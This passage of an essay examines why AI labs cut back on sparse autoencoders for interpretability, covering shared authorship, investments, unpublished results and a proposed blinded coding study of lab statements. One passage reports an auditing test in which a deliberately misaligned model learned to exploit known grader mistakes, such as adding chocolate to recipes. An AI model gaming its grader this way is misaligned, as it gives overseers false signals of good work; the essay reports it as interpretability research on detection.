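When Google DeepMind cut back on SAEs in March 2025, it cited failures at other groups as well as its own. It cited Farrell and colleagues' finding that SAEs were poor at removing dangerous biological knowledge, but Conmy's publication list shows that he co-wrote both that study and DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind also cited Apollo Research's work on detecting deception. Heimersheim had worked on detecting deception at Apollo before he joined DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*.

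*SAEBench* is also less independent than it looks. Its 14 authors, as listed in the references of a later benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (2026), include Nanda and Conmy, Sam Marks of Anthropic, and David Chanin, who later criticised some of *SAEBench*'s measures. So at least four of the main tests had Nanda or Conmy as an author: *SAEBench*, the study of 113 tasks, the study of biological knowledge and DeepMind's own experiment. Stanford's *AxBench* and EleutherAI's work on random seeds had neither.

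Because these four papers share some authors, they cannot show that four groups independently became disillusioned with SAEs. DeepMind also relied less on outside evidence than its list of other groups' failures suggests. The overlap does not make the results wrong, and Kantamneni and Engels published their code, so anyone can check whether an SAE probe underperforms.

The public statements overlap too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team thanked five Anthropic researchers, including Marks and Jack Lindsey, for comments on drafts. The team also named Marks, Lindsey and Christopher Potts of Stanford among the people who had made similar points earlier. Lindsey did not announce Anthropic's own change of goal until 3 December 2026. Because Anthropic had influenced DeepMind's statement before it was published, it makes little sense to ask which company copied the other.

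Survey statisticians have a simple formula for this kind of problem. If *n* observations all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With five organisations and a correlation of 0.25, that is 5 / 2 = 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5 it is about 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation between labs' research decisions, but it need not be very high to remove most of the value of having five cases.

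The shared-evidence explanation predicts that groups will move together because they read the same results, so correlation between their decisions does not count against it. But imitation, hiring and a shared fear of advanced AI would also lead groups to move together.

Some ideas seem to have arisen separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a method close to NLAs at about the same time, and that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had independently proposed a similar design in 2023. SAEs became popular that same year, so the idea of describing activations in words was not a reaction to their failure. The separation is incomplete, however, because Chalnev had written a paper with Conmy in 2024 on using SAEs to improve steering.

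### Shared money and tools

Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round of April 2025. This gave Anthropic a financial interest in a company that was then selling access to SAE features, and gave Goodfire a prominent supporter. But the investment was small for Anthropic, since the entire round equaled about 0.3% of the revenue Anthropic reported for the first half of 2026 ($50 million / $16.286 billion). Even if the stake has since grown several times in value, it is unlikely to have decided which methods Anthropic's researchers used.

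Anthropic's investment in Goodfire probably matters more to Goodfire than to Anthropic, because Goodfire needs the goodwill of AI companies. The investment makes Goodfire a less independent judge of Anthropic's methods, just as its work for OpenAI does with OpenAI's models.

Shared tools can also make separate studies fail for the same reason. DeepMind's detection experiment and *AxBench* both used Gemma 2 models, and *AxBench* took its concepts from Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues used Gemma Scope for their main results. If these SAEs had an unusual flaw, such as too little chat in their training data, it could have skewed the results of several of the best-known tests. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model, using SAEs of a different design trained by another group, so a flaw in Gemma Scope cannot explain all the failures.

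The same thing could happen with newer methods. Neuronpedia, a website that supplied descriptions of latents for the 113-task study, now also hosts Anthropic's NLAs (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). OpenAI has released its weight-sparse models and the code for viewing their circuits. If academics soon agree on whether NLAs are useful, many of them may have tested the same few downloaded NLAs.

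### What companies do not publish

In early April 2025, soon after DeepMind published its negative results, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's lead in AI.

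Such rules could distort the record in either direction, by hiding valuable successes or embarrassing failures. Suppose a lab tests SAEs ten times and they do well in five. If it publishes four of the failures and only one of the successes, readers see an 80% failure rate instead of 50%. If it does the reverse, they see 20%. DeepMind's published failure concerned an open Gemma model and a method that competitors already knew about. Publishing it revealed little to competitors and did not reflect badly on Gemini, so we can infer little from it about what the company may have held back.

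Unpublished failures also distort the apparent order of events. Suppose three labs privately see SAEs fail in mid-2024, which gives each its own scientific reason to cut back, but only one publishes, in March 2025. If the other two cut back in the autumn of 2024, they seem to have acted without evidence, and readers may suspect a commercial motive. If they announce their decisions late in 2025, they seem to be following the lab that published.

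There is evidence of this problem at Google DeepMind. MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a profile of the team's leader, dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024. The main public tests came out at least six months later, and his team released the first Gemma Scope in between. If the date is right, those tests could not have started his doubts about the larger goal, though they could have strengthened them. He might have been reacting to private results, slow progress in interpretability or faster progress in AI. The profile describes a gradual change in retrospect, so a note written in the summer of 2024 would be much better evidence.

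Even when a company publishes, it may publish late. Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February 2026, but did not publish the method until 7 May. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that a six-page version followed three weeks later. Estimates of when a company used interpretability can easily be wrong by months if they rely on the dates of such documents.

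Some habits reduce the bias. In its informal updates, Anthropic shares small results that it does not expect to turn into papers. Researchers also sometimes publish bad news about methods they helped to create. After the NLA paper, Kantamneni and his co-workers reported that tools for reading activations gave AI agents "no uplift" in a new evaluation called CHIVE. But one reader thanked Nanda for announcing DeepMind's change of goal because "Most people pivot quietly", and a study of public statements will miss the quiet changes.

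### Records that would separate the explanations

Seven kinds of record would help most. The table gives what each explanation predicts for them.

| Record | Shared evidence | Product pressure | Safety urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of internal tests and decisions | Tests fail, then the group decides | The decision follows a budget or launch plan, and may precede the tests | The decision follows an incident or a more capable model |
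| Computing and staff budgets | SAE work shrinks, and other basic research gains | Basic research shrinks, and product work gains | Urgent safety work gains, even at high cost |
| Success criteria written before a test | SAEs miss a scientific target | SAEs miss a target for cost, speed or sales | SAEs cannot catch a dangerous behaviour in time |
| Requests from product teams | No effect on the choice of method | Requests come first and match the new work | Safety or incident teams make the decisive requests |
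| Customer contracts | Methods change after tests, whatever customers want | Customers ask for a method, or stop paying for it | Customers want help with incidents or audits |
| Accounts from former staff | People recall arguments about results | People recall arguments about money or launches | People recall arguments about danger and time |
| Projects ended despite good results | Rare | Common where a project had no commercial use | Common where a project would take too long |

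Linear probes were both cheaper and more accurate than SAEs, so either cost or poor results could explain a switch to them. The final row avoids this problem. If a company stopped a project that was meeting its scientific targets, poor results cannot be the reason. The researchers' next work would help show whether the company was more concerned with sales or safety. Projects that continued despite poor results would also be useful, because they might reveal a customer or senior supporter whom the evidence had not persuaded.

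Internal dates from Anthropic would be especially helpful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both NLAs and SAEs as tools for AI agents investigating a misaligned model, and the SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. The model had learned to exploit known mistakes in the system that graded its answers, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. The SAEs had a feature for chocolate in recipes but missed the general idea of exploiting the grading system, which the NLAs often revealed.

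This result weakens the case for SAEs more than the detection tests did, because it concerns discovery, their main remaining strength. The SAE was trained only on general text. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the misbehaving model's own data, though an investigator may not have that data. If Anthropic got this result before it decided to concentrate on NLAs, it had a strong scientific reason of its own. A later result would support the decision but could not have caused it. The paper gives the publication date, which does not establish whether the test or the decision came first.

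Success criteria are most useful when someone can prove they were written before the result was known. DeepMind's team says it predicted that SAE probes would generalise better, and a dated copy of that prediction would show that the team had been ready to be persuaded either way. A company could prove the date without revealing its plans by publishing a digital fingerprint of the document before a test and releasing the text later, so that anyone could check that the two match.

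### What is available now

Outsiders can already collect publication dates, author lists, job advertisements, software releases and personal websites. The approximate dates of the moves above came from these sources, which also show where some of the staff went. Outsiders can also interview people who have left.

Coxon would be an unusual witness because he worked on sparse models at OpenAI and then went to Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he warned that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This is strong evidence that he worried about the race between companies, but it doesn't show why either company chose its interpretability methods. An interviewer would have to ask narrower questions, such as who proposed ending a project, what results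 they had seen by then and where the researchers went next.

Former employees may have grievances or confidentiality agreements, while current ones depend on the company. If someone who left angrily and someone who stayed give the same order of events, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two people who left angrily or two who stayed.

Getting budgets, product requests, contracts and most internal dates would require the companies' cooperation, but they would not have to publish everything. For budgets, it would be enough to disclose the share of the interpretability team's computing power that went to SAEs each quarter, without the total. For dates, an outside reviewer could read the original messages and confirm only whether the tests came before the decision. OpenAI already gives outside assessors access to some internal material to look for misaligned behaviour,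 so a limited review of this kind is practical.

Companies whose records support a flattering explanation have more reason to release them, which biases disclosure. It would help if companies agreed on which records to release before anyone had looked at them.

### A study outsiders could run

A small team could learn a lot from public documents alone. It would gather every dated document since October 2023 in which one of the five groups gives a reason for adopting, keeping, reducing or replacing SAEs, or for changing its larger goal. Papers, announcements, job advertisements and authors' forum comments would all count. The team would choose its search terms before it began gathering, so that nobody could leave out an inconvenient document.

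An assistant would then cut the documents into short passages and remove dates and the names of people, companies and products. Otherwise, a reader who already believes that OpenAI cares mainly about products might see a commercial motive in a sentence that would seem scientific if it came from a university. Two trained readers from outside the field would independently code each passage, then guess which group wrote it. Random guesses among five groups would be right about 20% of the time, so a much higher rate would show that the blinding had failed.

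Before coding the passages, the team would publish what each explanation predicts about when labs changed tools, their reasons, what they switched to and what they still use sparse autoencoders for. It would also publish which results would count against each explanation. For example, the team might decide to reject shared evidence as a general explanation for the changes if fewer than half of the relevant passages cite test results.

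The team would also report how often the two readers agreed, after allowing for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they judge whether each of 100 passages gives test results as a reason. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 35, so they agree on 75%. The first reader says yes 55 times and the second 50 times. They would agree by chance on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. That is too low to support strong conclusions, so the team should clarify its instructions and try again with new passages.

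Because the same people appear in so many places, the team should also repeat its analysis leaving out one prominent author at a time. If the shared-evidence explanation looks convincing only when Nanda's documents are included, the study has mostly measured one person's reasons. A stricter version would also leave out papers by Nanda's former MATS students, of whom there are about 50.

At five minutes a passage, coding 300 passages would take the two readers about 50 hours in total. Collecting and anonymising the documents would probably take longer.

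### Coding one passage

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, for example, the DeepMind team describes its tests and then writes that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that a purpose-built dataset is better when there is a clear thing to study. It gave SAE research lower priority "as a result". The team thought the technique had some use, but it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". The team adds that it would have struggled to reach this conclusion without proxy tasks.

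The passage does not name the company, but "proxy tasks" is so typical of this team that the assistant should replace it with "practical tests". A reader might then code the passage like this.

| Question | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Tool | The decision concerns SAE research |
| How far? | Reduced | The team still values the technique |
| Are test results a reason? | Yes | The decision follows from the tests |
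| Are the group's own costs, customers or deadlines a reason? | No | The investment is the whole field's |
| Are incidents or more capable models a reason? | No | The passage mentions neither |
| What use remains? | Discovery | The team says so directly |

The fourth answer is most likely to cause disagreement, because a second reader could see the word "investment" and code a financial motive. The instructions therefore need a rule. If, for instance, cost counts only when the writers mention their own organisation's money, computing power or staff, the answer is no.

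The fifth answer would be different for other parts of the same document, where the team attributes its change of goal to rapid progress in AI and the possibility that AGI will arrive soon. A reader who gave the whole document a single code would have to choose between explanations for two different decisions.

Once the readers had finished, the assistant would restore the date. The team wrote this passage nine months after it announced the decision, so hindsight may have affected it. As a check, the readers could also code the March announcement without knowing that it describes the same decision. The announcement gives much the same reasons, so the team's explanation for switching tools hardly changed in those nine months.
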